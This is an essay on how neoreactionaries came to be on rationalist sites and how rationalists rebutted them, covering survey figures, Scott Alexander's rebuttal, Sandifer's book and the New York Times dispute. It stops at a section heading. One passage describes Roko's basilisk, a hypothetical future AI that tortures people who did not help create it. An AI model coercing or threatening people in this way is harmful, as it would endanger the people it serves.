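# The Rationalist Community and Neoreaction: Overlap, Rejection and the Critics' Claims

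## How neoreactionaries came to be on rationalist sites, and how many there were (2007–2015)

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, many of whom worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It developed around three websites. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote much of it. The forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, grew out of that blog. The psychiatrist Scott Siskind, writing as Scott Alexander, posted on LessWrong before he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013.

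Neoreaction, or NRx, is a political philosophy that rejects democracy and equality and favours rule by a monarch or a corporate-style chief executive. Its followers also call it the Dark Enlightenment. Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, began it in 2007 on his blog Unqualified Reservations, where he wrote as Mencius Moldbug. From about 2010 to 2015 his followers were a visible minority on the rationalist sites, and people have argued ever since about what their presence meant. In doing so, they often don't distinguish between reading neoreactionaries, giving them a place to write, agreeing with some of their claims, and sharing their politics, though the number of people who did each differs a great deal.

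### Yarvin's doctrine

Yarvin starts by arguing that elected politicians hold little real power in the United States, because power follows opinion, and universities and the press make opinion. He calls these institutions collectively the "Cathedral". In his account, nobody directs it. Professors and journalists do better in their careers if they hold progressive views, so they converge on those views, much as the clergy of an established church would, and policy drifts leftward whichever party wins elections.

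His replacement is a state run as a joint-stock company. Shareholders would appoint a chief executive and dismiss one who lost them money. Residents would be customers with no vote. Their protection would be the ability to leave, since a country that treated its productive residents badly would lose them and the revenue they bring. But a ruler who answers only to shareholders would also have a reason to stop residents from leaving.

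In *The Darkness Before the Right*, an introduction to the movement for the website The Awl, MacDougald sets out the British philosopher Nick Land's fuller case against elections, made in support of the same scheme. Land argues that politicians cannot plan past the next vote, and that parties compete to buy support with public money, so the state's share of the economy keeps rising. MacDougald takes the critique seriously but doubts its factual claims. He argues that authoritarian governments do not seem more stable than democracies, and that the left's hold on humanities departments has not given it control of tax rates or kept the unions strong.

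MacDougald also finds three strands in the movement: religious traditionalists, white nationalists and "techno-commercialists", who want a capitalist technocracy on the model of Singapore. They quarrel, but they share a belief in inherited differences between people that, in MacDougald's words, "bleeds easily into outright racism". The techno-commercialists, with their programmers and science fiction, were closest to the rationalists, but the two groups disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky had built a research institute to work on how to make a machine far more intelligent than people serve human goals. Land ridicules the idea that people could do this, and he thinks attempts to stop such a machine's arrival are futile.

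### First contacts

Overcoming Bias and Unqualified Reservations opened within six months of each other and shared some readers. Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias while Yudkowsky was writing there, and in 2010 he debated Hanson in person over futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters should choose goals and betting markets should choose policies.

Yudkowsky's essays teach Bayesian reasoning, in which a person uses the rules of probability to adjust the strength of each belief as evidence comes in. Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, attacked this method on his own blog, and one of his main points was that Bayesians are on crack. He read the rationalists and opposed them, but he was not a member of their community.

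Michael Anissimov, an insider who came to share neoreactionary politics, makes it harder to treat the two groups as separate. He had been on the staff of Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute and since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After he left, he and some friends set up a neoreactionary site called More Right, a pun on LessWrong. Other neoreactionaries met on LessWrong and then started side blogs because they wanted somewhere else to write, which suggests that the forum did not suit them very well.

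The two circles also shared a patron in Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, later invested in Tlon, the company Yarvin co-founded to build the computing platform Urbit. In 2009 Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and MacDougald notes that Land was delighted to cite the line. Thiel's funding shows that the two circles overlapped in Silicon Valley and that he took an interest in both, but it is poor evidence that the people he funded agreed with each other or with him.

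### Counting neoreactionaries

Alexander compiled LessWrong's reader survey in these years. One question asked respondents to describe their politics using a short list of broad labels. Others allowed more specific answers, and a few dozen people each year picked or wrote in "reactionary" or, in 2014, "neoreactionary". The table, drawn from *2012 Survey Results*, the 2013 survey and *2014 Survey Results*, shows these counts alongside the broad labels.

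| Year | Respondents | Liberal | Libertarian | Socialist or social democrat | Conservative | Reactionary or neoreactionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 427 (36.0%) | 359 (30.3%) | 326 (27.5%) | 35 (3.0%) | 30 (2.5%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 580 (35.5%) | 437 (26.7%) | 502 (30.7%) | 64 (3.9%) | 40 (2.4%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 416 (27.7%) | 379 (25.2%) | 585 (38.9%) | 67 (4.5%) | 29 (1.9%) |

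The last column comes from a different question, so each person in it also appears in one of the columns to its left. Liberals, libertarians and socialists each outnumbered neoreactionaries by more than ten to one in every year. LessWrong commenters often gave the neoreactionary share as 3 per cent. That is a little high as a share of all respondents, but about right for 2013 excluding the quarter who skipped the question.

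Reactionaries outnumbered conservatives on the same question by 30 to 24 in 2012 and by 29 to 23 in 2014. When respondents could use their own words in 2012, 19 called themselves "Moldbuggian", five were monarchists and three were fascists, and one more would accept fascism only if he could be the leader. A visitor to LessWrong who met someone well to the right of the libertarians was therefore about as likely to have met a follower of Yarvin as an ordinary conservative. Reactionaries must have made a stronger impression than their numbers would suggest. The group never grew larger. *2022 Survey Results* lists three reactionaries, 1.8 per cent of a much smaller set of respondents.

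These figures come from self-selected respondents, and Alexander doubted that he had reached the whole community. Some of his friends in its inner circles had not heard of the 2012 survey until he told them about it. About half of the respondents were lurkers, who read but never wrote, and only some 600 had ever posted or commented. If all 30 reactionaries were among those 600, they made up 5 per cent of that group. A head count also doesn't show how much each person wrote or whether other readers agreed.

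Alexander regarded neoreactionaries as distinct enough to ask about by name. Slate Star Codex's 2014 *SSC Survey* has a yes-or-no item on identifying as a neoreactionary, next to similar items on feminism and effective altruism. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) covers about 5,500 readers and breaks down their politics by how often they commented. Of those who placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, 58.9 per cent were left of centre and 31.9 per cent right of it. Lurkers averaged 4.5. People who commented many times a week averaged 6.3, which is right of centre, but there were only 45 of them.

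Alexander concluded that comments still leaned very slightly left overall, because every other group did. But he gave more weight to the number of people than to the number of comments. If "many times a week" means ten, the 45 people in that group write 450 comments a week, while the thousand or so who comment about once a month write perhaps 250. A right-leaning group that made up less than 1 per cent of readers could therefore have supplied a large part of what a visitor saw. These commenters were not necessarily neoreactionaries, and the figures are from 2017, after the period covered here. Alexander did guess that he had picked up "a few extra conservatives" in the years when he wrote more about the far right.

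Agreement with particular neoreactionary claims was much more common than support for neoreaction itself. The surveys asked about "human biodiversity" (HBD), a label favoured by people who hold that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence; critics call it race science. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents were slightly unfavourable on average: LessWrong users gave it 2.7 in 2013 and 2.93 in 2014, and Slate Star Codex readers gave it 2.7 in 2017. But in 2014 at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who answered, about 330, gave it a 4 or a 5, compared with 29 neoreactionaries. The label is vague, and a 4 may mean anything from firm belief to a feeling that the subject deserves a hearing, but the 2 per cent figure for neoreactionaries leaves out this larger group and so does not show the full extent of the overlap.

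### What the discussions were like

LessWrong had a norm against discussing politics, which went back to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. He called politics "the mind-killer" and advised people who wanted to practise clear thinking to avoid current party disputes, where people use arguments as weapons. The norm kept most campaign talk off the forum but did less to keep out neoreaction, whose proponents presented it as political theory.

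The best source on how neoreactionaries came to be on rationalist sites is a 2014 LessWrong thread with 621 comments, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* The person who started it had discovered the movement through LessWrong, had seen from the survey that the site had some neoreactionaries, and wanted to hear how they had converted. A few explained. One had been interested in how societies treat things as sacred, and found neoreactionary bloggers receptive to discussing it. Another had grown up in Massachusetts and turned conservative out of disgust with the local Democrats.

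But most of the discussion came from people who were not neoreactionaries. One participant observed that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber those by actual neoreactionaries. He called the doctrine "catnip" for the forum because it was radical, had a history to study, and was free of the stale quarrels of television politics. He enjoyed reading it but distrusted his enjoyment, and promised to limit himself to one comment a month on the subject. Another participant said he had upvoted a neoreactionary's answer for its clarity, though he rejected the politics, and warned that outsiders could mistake such votes for support. A third thought neoreaction deserved about as much credence as creationism and that LessWrong should dismiss it without debate. Someone replied that creationism had already been debated, but neoreaction was a new idea that somebody still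 had to refute.

One reply is evidently Alexander's, since the writer complains about his own reputation and recommends his own blog. He describes a loop in which somebody links LessWrong with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total", and people then come to the forum to question them. That prominent discussion leads more people to make the link and more to come and ask, until everyone is certain that the forum is full of neoreactionaries and its enemies have their headline. His number was too low, as his own survey had found three or four times as many, but the mechanism is plausible, and the thread is an example of it. Another participant said LessWrong was the only place where he had ever heard of neoreaction.

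Alexander advised taking the subject to a Slate Star Codex open thread. He chose to host neoreactionaries even though he disagreed with them and had published a long rebuttal, the Anti-Reactionary FAQ, the year before. He moderated commenters based on their conduct. *Comments / Register Of Bans*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the current rule that a comment must be at least two of true, necessary and kind. He described his policy as a "Reign of Terror", yet he marked each warning and ban in red in the thread and kept a public list. A commenter under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a LessWrong post, credited that openness for much of the blog's open-minded atmosphere. Under such rules, a courteous neoreactionary could stay as long as he liked. He could also expect other readers to argue with him. One challenged "whatever reactionaries are scurrying around",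 starting from the fact that so few monarchies are left.

In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander reported often hearing that his comment section leaned far to the right, and he despaired of shaking off the label "neoreactionary sympathizer". He thought contrast explained both, since people who know only discussions dominated by the left will see an even mix as right-wing, and a writer who treats neoreactionaries with ordinary respect will look like their friend. He admitted he could not prove that the typical commenter resembled the typical survey-taker, and the 2017 figures suggest the complaints had some basis on this point.

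He later tightened the rules. On the blog's discussion board on Reddit, the moderators moved race, gender and Trump into a single thread so that people could avoid reading about them, according to Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019). In Slate Star Codex's *OT74* (2017), he banned the terms "human biodiversity" and "hbd" from the comments. He wanted to protect himself and readers who used their real names from hostile outsiders, and to make people argue for particular claims instead of signaling allegiance. Commenters could still discuss the claims themselves.

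### The Breitbart origin story

In March 2016 the right-wing news site Breitbart published a guide to the alt-right, a loose far-right movement active online during the Trump campaign. According to the guide, neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". Tens of thousands of people shared the guide on Facebook.

The dates rule out LessWrong as the source of neoreactionary doctrine. Yarvin started Unqualified Reservations in April 2007 and set out his main ideas there over the next two years. LessWrong opened in 2009. Overcoming Bias is a few months older than Yarvin's blog, but he drew on the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle and the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises, and he dismissed the site's method. Land did not come to his ideas through LessWrong either. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, then moved to Shanghai,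 and MacDougald traces his thought to Nietzsche, Georges Bataille and a strange kind of Marxism.

Neoreaction became a group with its own blogs and jargon after 2009, and LessWrong was one of the places where its members met. The blog More Right came out of that community, and its name is a play on LessWrong's. Breitbart was wrong to say that neoreaction began on LessWrong, though the movement did find recruits there.

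### Why the groups overlapped

Some people in the 2014 thread believed that rationalist ideas themselves led people to neoreaction. One argued that LessWrong prepares clever liberals for it by teaching that the universe owes nobody fairness, that biology constrains people, and that systems follow their incentives whatever anyone intends. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer has since written a book arguing that the two groups' ideas are related. The survey counts against the strong form of this view, because everyone on the forum met the same teaching, yet in each of the three years more than nine in ten respondents called themselves liberal, libertarian or socialist. Still, 2 per cent is a large share for a philosophy that hardly anyone in the general population had heard of, so something was drawing them in.

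Neoreactionaries came to rationalist sites partly because LessWrong readers liked proposals that sounded mad but came with reasons. Neoreaction was one of several such proposals, and in 2014 the forum had 41 futarchists and 29 neoreactionaries. Tolerance probably mattered more. When most forums ban a view, the people who hold it gather on the few that allow it, even if they convert no one. LessWrong and Slate Star Codex let people argue about race, sex and monarchy if they were civil, at a time when few other places with intelligent readers did. Shared social circles explain the rest, since programmers around San Francisco read the same blogs, went to the same parties and took money from the same investors.

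Most neoreactionaries on rationalist sites arrived with their views already half formed. But the forum also introduced neoreaction to readers who would not otherwise have come across it, and some of them, like Anissimov's friends at More Right, went on to write in support of it.

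## Scott Alexander's rebuttal and other rationalist rejections (2013–2025)

Yarvin's essays were so long that curious LessWrong readers complained they could not find his point. In March 2013 Scott Alexander published a summary on Slate Star Codex, "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell". He wrote it as a sympathiser would, although he disagreed with the doctrine and later argued against it. Rationalists call this steelmanning, which means stating an opponent's case in its strongest form before answering it, so that the answer doesn't rely on attacking a weak version.

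In one passage of his summary of neoreaction, Alexander wrote in a neoreactionary's voice that Western societies have moved left for several centuries and give professorships to critics who want them to move left faster. In this account, someone who proposes undoing a change, such as women's right to vote, loses jobs and friends. A blogger who followed the movement thought the summary passed the "ideological Turing test", meaning that nobody could tell an opponent had written it.

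By October Alexander worried that he had argued the neoreactionaries' case too well. He had picked the arguments he found strong, which were often not the ones they cared about. *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, his rebuttal of more than 30,000 words, addressed what they had actually written. It quoted mostly Yarvin and Anissimov of More Right, who stated his claims plainly and gave evidence for them.

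### Is society getting worse?

Anissimov had described present society as in "a state of severe decline", citing problems such as crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness. Neoreactionaries blame a leftward movement that has run through the whole West since at least the French Revolution, so Alexander argued that, to support their case, an indicator would need to have worsened over a long period and in most Western countries. He found none that had. Suicide in the United States fell by about 20 per cent between 1960 and 2002, the years of civil rights and feminism. Happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long records. Alexander mostly blamed the recession for the rise in the American suicide rate from 1999 to 2010, but the recession began only at the end of 2007, so it cannot explain the earlier years of the rise.

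On crime, Anissimov had used a chart showing a steep rise in Britain's indictable offences over the twentieth century. Alexander objected that police record more crime when there are more police, and that Parliament keeps changing what counts. Recorded larceny in Britain, for example, fell by two-thirds in 1855 because a new law raised the minimum value a thief had to take. He proposed looking at homicide instead, since police investigate killings however busy they are and the definition of death doesn't change. In his figures, which start in 1950, British homicide stayed roughly level while recorded violent crime rose sharply.

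Yarvin's version of the argument went further back. He liked to quote a claim from a British book of the 1870s that a man of ordinary strength could walk anywhere in the country, at any hour, without a thought of danger. Alexander responded with figures from a history of Victorian crime, which gives a usual rate of about 1.5 homicides a year per 100,000 people and a peak of 2 in 1865. The United Nations figure for Britain when he wrote was 1.2. He added that the Victorians panicked about violent street robbery in 1856 and 1862.

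But according to the same history, the rate fell to about 1 by the end of the 1880s and dropped further after 1900. On these figures, Britain's rate in 2013 was lower than in 1865 but slightly higher than in 1900, a difference that Alexander's comparison with the Victorian average obscures.

A commenter called James James pressed this point under *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), a post on the blog Isegoria that quoted early replies to Alexander. He put the historic low between 1880 and 1910, and argued that medicine has hidden the rise in violence since then, because surgeons now save people who would once have died. He cited a 2002 study by Anthony Harris and colleagues, who estimated that without recent medical advances the United States would have had 50,000 to 115,000 homicides a year instead of 15,000 to 20,000, roughly three to seven times as many. If even a factor of three held for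 Britain, the modern rate of 1.2 would become 3.6, more than double the usual Victorian figure.

Alexander had expected the objection, and noted that aggravated assaults in America had more than halved in twenty years. That is good evidence about the 1990s and 2000s, but not about 1900. The medical estimate has a weakness too, because it relies on counts of recorded assaults, the kind of figure Alexander had used homicide rates to avoid. Neither side settled the Victorian comparison. But Alexander did show that crime was not an emergency in 2013, which was nearly enough to answer Yarvin, who was using crime to justify a state with unlimited power.

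Foseti, a neoreactionary blogger, objected that he had never read a reactionary who argued that everything was getting worse. He wrote that reactionaries actually claim that improving technology hides decline in almost everything else. Nick Land, writing as Outsideness, added that progressives squander the wealth capitalism produces on causes that do nothing for further growth. Anissimov's list shows that at least one prominent neoreactionary had said something close to what Alexander attacked. But Foseti's claim is different, and charts of falling poverty do little to refute it.

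It is also very hard to test, because its defenders can credit any improvement to technology. T. Greer, another commenter under the Isegoria post, asked what evidence could count against it. Someone answered that reactionary thought is not a scientific thesis and need not be falsifiable. This is an odd defence, because the movement had been citing suicide rates as evidence.

In March 2014 Alexander put a note at the top of the FAQ saying he no longer endorsed all of it and that the section on decline was weaker than it should be. He also accepted the complaint that he had treated every neoreactionary as agreeing with Anissimov, but he still thought many of his conclusions were correct. Below the text he listed 17 replies, two of which he praised. He also deleted one example of a murderous monarch after a blogger called Jim challenged it.

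### Kings and presidents

The neoreactionary case for monarchy depends on the idea that a king whom nobody can challenge is free to govern well, while an elected politician has to buy votes and a dictator has to crush rivals. Yarvin cited Elizabeth I, arguing that she had no need to terrorise her subjects because her enemies could remove her only by killing her. Alexander replied that a ruler in that position has more to fear than a politician who can retire to the country. Elizabeth's family had faced six rebellions in two generations, and her government ran a secret police and banned newspapers. Only about 30 of 84 Roman emperors died of even remotely natural causes.

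Neoreactionaries also argued that monarchies kill fewer people than "demotist" states, Yarvin's term for governments that claim to rule in the people's name. This category includes Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as well as Britain and the United States. Alexander pointed out that nobody he knew was defending Stalin, and that liberal democracies had not killed millions of their own citizens.

Alexander's best counterexample was the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally and ran for profit. Between two and fifteen million people died there, and the killing eased after Belgium's parliament took the colony from him. It is the closest historical case to the state Yarvin wanted, with one owner, overwhelming force and an interest in revenue.

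On stability, Alexander imagined the American presidency as a dynasty that had passed through 43 successions without a violent dispute. He counted the Civil War separately, as a regional secession, although the Southern states seceded because they would not accept the winner of the 1860 election. His confidence has also dated, because in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to keep a defeated president in office. Even so, few monarchies have a comparable record over two centuries.

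Alexander's comparison of the two Koreas is weaker. He presented them as a controlled experiment in which the hereditary, tradition-minded half starved and the democratic half grew rich. But North Korea began as a communist state, which Yarvin would call demotist, and much of South Korea's growth came under military rule. Ten years later, Alexander named South Korea's dictator Park Chung-hee among the autocrats who had led their countries to prosperity.

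### Why societies move left

Yarvin traced progressive beliefs to Protestant Christianity and held that universities and newspapers, which he called the Cathedral, spread them. Alexander found welfare, religious tolerance and popular assemblies in ancient Rome, long before Protestantism or Harvard existed. He also looked up how *The New York Times* had covered gay rights. In the 1960s its news pages described gay people as "inverts" and treated their growing visibility as a problem. The paper changed its position only after activists had changed many other minds, so in this case it followed public opinion.

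He then collected American polls on 34 issues. Opinion had moved left on 19 and right on 13. Without the questions about women and minorities, it had moved left on 11 and right on 12. Opinion moved right on gun control and trade unions, which counts against the claim that the Cathedral controls what people think. However, these polls go back only about a generation, and Yarvin's claim is about centuries.

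For the longer period, Alexander suggested a different cause, growing wealth. The World Values Survey, an academic project that has polled people in about eighty countries, finds that populations become more secular and individualist as they grow richer, safer and more urban. The Industrial Revolution began around the time neoreactionaries say the trouble started. Alexander suggested ways industrialization might have changed values. For example, cheap contraception let women plan careers, and city workers who lost their jobs needed welfare because they had no farm to fall back on. He admitted that these were "just-so stories". The correlation cannot prove that wealth comes first, but it explains why Sweden is further left than the United States, where the supposed Cathedral is based.

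### A country run for profit

Alexander devoted a section to Yarvin's own proposal, the state as a joint-stock company, and doubted that shareholders would vote for profit. If banning abortion earned the American government $10 billion a year and every citizen held one share, each would gain about $30, and hardly anyone who supports abortion rights would change sides for that. He also argued that poor people would soon sell their shares, and that the billionaires who bought them would probably behave like Bill Gates, who has lost interest in making more money and works on malaria.

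A chief executive would not necessarily plan further ahead than a politician, either. Chief executives lasted 6.8 years on average, less than a two-term president. Investors also discount distant profits heavily. Alexander estimated that, at a 10 per cent cost of capital, profits more than thirty years away account for 4 per cent of a share's price. The figure is closer to 6 per cent for a steady stream of profits, but the difference does not affect his point.

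Yarvin himself had raised the worst problem, which was that a ruler who wanted only profit would see millions of Californians as liabilities and could raise the value of the state by killing them. He answered that a government of law does not commit mass murder, that the king would have promised to protect his subjects, and that God would not approve. Alexander replied that this government writes the law. And subjects can hold a ruler to a promise only if he needs their consent, which is the constraint Yarvin wanted to abolish.

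Yarvin had fallback plans for people who could not earn their keep. The king could create jobs for them or hand them over to private guardians, an arrangement Yarvin conceded was slavery reinvented. As a last resort, they could live in sealed pods with virtual reality. Alexander's argument here is the strongest part of the FAQ because it relies on Yarvin's own account of the incentives and needs no disputed statistics.

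### What Alexander left alone

Some neoreactionaries held that black Americans have a lower average IQ for genetic reasons. Alexander rejected their politics on race but left open whether this claim was true. If it were, he wrote, it would be a reason not to expect equal results, but no reason to give up on equal opportunity, which black Americans still lacked. They were twice as likely to be poor as white Americans with the same IQ, and 50 per cent more likely to be unemployed. He also used an estimate by Richard Lynn, a psychologist known for ranking races by IQ, to argue that intelligence was falling too slowly to worry about. A private email from 2014 later made race the most disputed part of Alexander's position.

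He also judged governments almost entirely by their results. Many democrats would say that people have a right to vote even if a king would make them richer, an argument Alexander hardly discusses. His tone was also friendly. He compared neoreactionaries to communists, who had noticed real problems and proposed terrible solutions, and he liked the neoreactionaries' willingness to imagine whole new societies. He wrote that he would happily buy a science fiction novel set in one of Yarvin's societies, but he thought it irresponsible to impose such a system on anyone before volunteers had tried it.

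### Yudkowsky and the LessWrong regulars

Yudkowsky's criticism of Yarvin on LessWrong was much briefer: "Politics mindkilled him; he cannot separate the normative and the descriptive." He meant that partisanship had spoiled Yarvin's thinking and made him confuse how governments work with how they ought to work.

In November 2013 the news site TechCrunch published Klint Finley's *Geeks for Monarchy*, which introduced neoreactionaries to a large technology audience. Yudkowsky attached a note to an old LessWrong post whose author had asked why Yarvin was so popular there. "The answer is that he's not popular here," he wrote, citing the 2012 survey and accusing Finley of inventing an alternate reality. He referred readers to Alexander for arguments against neoreaction.

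LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* also cites a Tumblr post in which Yudkowsky explicitly rejected neoreaction. He evidently did not expect the denial to achieve much, since the post opens "This isn't going to work, but for the record". Sandifer, at least, does not dispute his position. In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she writes that her book no more implies that Yudkowsky is a neoreactionary than that Yarvin is a socialist.

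Yarvin returned the hostility. After Finley's article, he called Alexander a disciple of an "equally humorless" movement and compared LessWrong to Robespierre's Cult of Reason. He wrote that nobody can reduce wisdom to a formula. LessWrong members shared the insult in *Open Thread, November 23-30, 2013*, where one pointed out that the supposedly humorless movement recruited with Harry Potter fan fiction.

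In the same thread, ordinary members argued with neoreactionaries. One neoreactionary claimed that anyone who accepted the movement's criticisms of democracy was already more or less a neoreactionary. Others disagreed. One asked about someone who accepted both those criticisms and the progressive criticisms of monarchy, and another suggested studying Switzerland. A third granted that schools might teach political history with a bias, but said this was no reason to think reactionaries were right.

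### The 2023 verdict and Yarvin's later reach

In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* (2023), Alexander called the movement "stillborn" and thought it had amounted to a few hundred people on the internet playing at monarchy. Neoreactionaries had wanted a right-wing politics of competent elites, but in 2016 Donald Trump won by attacking elites. Young people who wanted a shocking kind of conservatism joined the alt-right. Others found the parts of neoreaction they liked elsewhere, such as in campaigns to build more housing or plans for new cities under special laws. Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine then damaged the idea that autocrats are competent, although Alexander warned that this could look different by 2030.

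Alexander tentatively concluded that the rebuttal had not been worth writing. Neoreactionaries took his attention as a sign of sympathy and filled his comment section for years. Their enemies also took it as a sign of sympathy and harassed him. These consequences don't bear on whether his arguments were right.

"Stillborn" fairly describes the organised movement, which never grew beyond a small minority even on LessWrong, but it fits Yarvin himself much less well. In 2021 J. D. Vance, then running for the Senate, mentioned Yarvin on a podcast while arguing that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with loyalists. In 2012 Yarvin had proposed retiring all government employees. Vance became vice president in January 2025, and *The New York Times* published a long interview with Yarvin the same month.

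Yarvin, whom the vice president has cited approvingly, has more influence than readers of Alexander's retrospective would expect. Still, that influence is easy to overstate. Conservatives wanted to shrink the civil service long before Yarvin, and a politician who borrows one proposal has not accepted rule by shareholders.

Alexander returned to the subject in May 2025 with *Moldbug Sold Out*. He now described Yarvin's ideas as having come close to power, but complained that Yarvin had abandoned them to get there. In the 2000s, Yarvin had feared populist dictators above all. He wanted an unelected ruler whom a board could dismiss, in a world of small competing states. To stop a coup, every weapon would need a cryptographic code to fire, and the board would hold the master key. He wanted his followers to avoid elections, protests and even journalism, because a reactionary who sought power through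 mass politics risked becoming another Hitler. By 2025, he was urging an elected populist to take more power without any of these protections.

In 2025, Yarvin argued that companies are monarchies and work well. He said that Apple is one and makes good laptops, while a California Department of Computing would make dreadful ones. He thought a randomly chosen Fortune 500 chief executive would run Washington much better than the people there now. Alexander answered that a company operates under a government that enforces its rules. If Apple's chief executive kept all the profits, the courts would stop him. A president with unlimited power has no such authority above him, and the younger Yarvin had invented his board and his coded weapons because he understood this.

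Alexander drew sixteen tests from Yarvin's old posts and scored the Trump administration at zero. The score is partly a joke, since one test is that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention, and the administration never promised to follow Yarvin's blueprint. Still, it is hard to rebut as evidence that Yarvin had abandoned his own conditions. Yarvin's defenders had replied to another critic, Cathy Young, that his writings include a way to remove a bad dictator, which is true, but Trump has not adopted it.

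Alexander himself had little faith in these safeguards. In 2013 he pointed out that an enemy could disable the coded weapons by jamming the network, and that they would be no help against a popular uprising. In 2025 he was judging Yarvin by Yarvin's own standards. He accepted that people may change their minds, but he had not seen Yarvin explain why the old warnings no longer applied. He also considered a more charitable explanation, that Yarvin believed a good reactionary must support whoever is in charge, as when Yarvin half-jokingly endorsed Joe Biden. But Yarvin's support for Trump seemed more sincere to him, and he attributed it to despair about the country.

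## The critics' case: Sandifer's book, the New York Times article and the 2014 email (2016–2021)

The rationalists' best-known critics accept that Yudkowsky and Alexander wrote against neoreaction, but argue that the two groups stayed close anyway and that Alexander rejected less of the doctrine than he let on. Elizabeth Sandifer made the first argument in a book, and *The New York Times* brought a version of it to a mass audience. The best evidence about Alexander's own views came from an email he wrote in 2014.

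### Sandifer's book

Sandifer began raising money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk* on Kickstarter in May 2016, and the book went on general release in 2017. Its three main characters are Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land. An early excerpt, published by Eruditorum Press under the same title, treats Yarvin and Land as the two poles of neoreaction proper and Yudkowsky as the representative of a broader rationalist movement.

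The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. He imagined a godlike future AI that would torture people who knew it was possible but did not help create it, so hearing the idea might put a reader in danger. Yudkowsky shut down the discussion, which helped make the idea famous.

Sandifer's book uses the basilisk mainly as a pattern. Roko started from ideas about AI that people on the forum took seriously and reached a horrifying conclusion. Sandifer finds related trouble in Yarvin and Land. She argues that Yarvin keeps asking Marx's questions about who holds power but turns away before he has to deal with Marx's answers. By her count, he mentioned Marx 113 times in more than a million words, and Hitler 469 times. Land spent his academic career pursuing the idea that civilisation was heading for a terrible end of its own making.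 In her telling, he found that end, had a breakdown, and turned to neoreaction instead of following his philosophy to its conclusion. Literary criticism of this kind can show that the three men's arguments have similar shapes, but not that any of them shares another's politics.

When rationalists complained about her book, Sandifer wrote that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary" and had shown active hostility to the movement's worst beliefs. She said she had needed someone in the book who wasn't evil, and called him one of the good guys, though also a crackpot. But she maintained that his followers "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily".

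Her evidence was mostly a chain of personal connections. Some of these, such as Anissimov's move from Yudkowsky's institute to More Right, are real cases of people in one group joining the other. Others are much weaker. Land wrote a novella with a character called Alex Scott, who voices one of Alexander's theories about why humans have not met aliens. She lists Alexander partly because he wrote a refutation of neoreaction, which is a strange thing to count as overlap. Sandifer also relied on former members who recalled that a "significant chunk" of LessWrong had been vocally neoreactionary and that a larger chunk had been willing to listen. In the surveys, the first group was around 2 per cent of respondents. That supports her more careful statement that neoreactionaries were overrepresented compared with the rest of the world.

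Rationalists replied that putting Yudkowsky in the same book as Yarvin smears him whatever the text contains. Yudkowsky raised this worry himself, as did nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles whom Sandifer called a white nationalist. Under her post on Eruditorum Press, he wrote that the book would have had much the same effect on the "false Yudkowsky-NRx narrative" if it had contained only pictures of Teletubbies. He had a point, since far more people hear of a book than read it, and the disclaimer was in a blog post. Still, a critic may compare writers who disagree, and these writers did read and answer one another. Nydwracu's activity in both circles also made him an awkward person to argue for keeping them apart. In the same comment he mentioned that perhaps a third of rationalists had not blocked him, which suggests that he had friends among them but that most wanted nothing to do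 with him.

Sandifer later told the story with less care. In 2016 she wrote that the basilisk had not frightened a huge number of people, but in 2022, in Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, she described an "epic meltdown" among "AI cultists". She also said Yarvin had won his first readers on Overcoming Bias before leaving for his own blog. He did comment there, but the two blogs started so close together that he had little time to build a following there first.

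### The dispute over Alexander's surname

In early 2020 Alexander learned that Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, was planning an article about Slate Star Codex. Metz told Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist friendly with the rationalists, that he was interested partly because they had been right about the coronavirus so early. Metz had also found out Alexander's surname and intended to print it.

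In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander said he objected because he thought patients who could read their psychiatrist's daily opinions would form too personal a relationship with him, and because he feared stalkers. In June 2020 he deleted the blog and replaced it with a post condemning the newspaper. About half a million people read the post, and some 8,000 signed a petition supporting him. Metz later wrote that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number on Twitter. Alexander left his job, and in January 2021 he began Astral Codex Ten under his real name.

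Metz defended his position in March 2024 to Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger who published their conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He said that Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and that a newspaper withholds facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He added that it had taken him less than five minutes to find Alexander's full name.

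The fact that anyone could find Alexander's surname in five minutes is a fair answer to the fear of stalkers, but not to the worry about patients. A patient already knew the surname, and an article in a major newspaper would lead anyone who searched for it straight to the blog. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* makes a related argument, that nobody can be both a psychiatrist and the leader of an online community to the same person. It argues that Alexander would have had to choose between the roles eventually, but that the *Times* had no right to choose for him.

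Alexander had published his own name by the time the article appeared, so the dispute over naming him has no bearing on whether Metz described the blog accurately.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

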